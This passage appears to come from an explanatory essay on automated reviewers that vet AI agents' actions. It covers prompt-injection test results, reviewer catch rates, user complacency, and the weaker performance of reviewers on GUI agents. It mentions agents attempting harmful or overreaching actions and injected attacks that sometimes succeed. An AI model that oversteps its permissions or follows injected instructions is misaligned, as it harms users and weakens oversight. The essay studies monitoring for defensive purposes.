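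The GUI results on prompt injection show little about how well the reviewer catches attacks, because the models resisted nearly all of them without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, ran 720 attacks, including some on tasks in a browser operated through screenshots. None succeeded against three Claude models in Auto mode, but even with permission checks off, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average.

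### Does a reviewer just move complacency up a level?

People may stop checking the agent because the reviewer does it, and then nobody checks the reviewer. Research on rare failures suggests that this will happen, since users will see very few of the reviewer's mistakes. It doesn't follow that they would be better off without it. If the reviewer stops a share a of harmful actions, and users catch a share h of the rest, together they stop

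a + (1 − a)h.

Even if complacency reduces h to zero, the reviewer still stops a. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers would have added only 0.6 points to the reviewer's 89 percent, so their complacency would have made very little difference.

An automated reviewer can still make things worse if it replaces a person who catches more than it does. Someone who stops 95 percent of overreach would be worse off relying on a reviewer that stops 83 percent. On GUI tasks, a person may be able to catch far less and still do better than the reviewer. The reviewer in *OSGuard* prevented 2 of 17 unsafe outcomes, or 12 percent, which is no better than the 13.6 percent that Anthropic's inattentive testers caught. The tasks were very different, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that results for coding agents apply to GUI agents.

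People might also give the agent riskier work because they trust the reviewer. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more got through than with the testers alone. A reviewer that stops only 12 percent would leave no such margin. In the Conleash study, 14 of 16 participants said they would use automated review only for low-stakes tasks, but now that it is a default, many people will use it without making that choice.

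Checking is easier for a developer to measure when a program does it instead of a person. Anthropic was able to run its reviewer on 10,000 recorded actions, and the reviewer's catch rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. A developer could do the same with recorded GUI tasks and publish the misses and false blocks separately for payments, messages and deletions. Such tests wouldn't establish which Alex shared the hotel room, so the agent would still have to ask the traveler.
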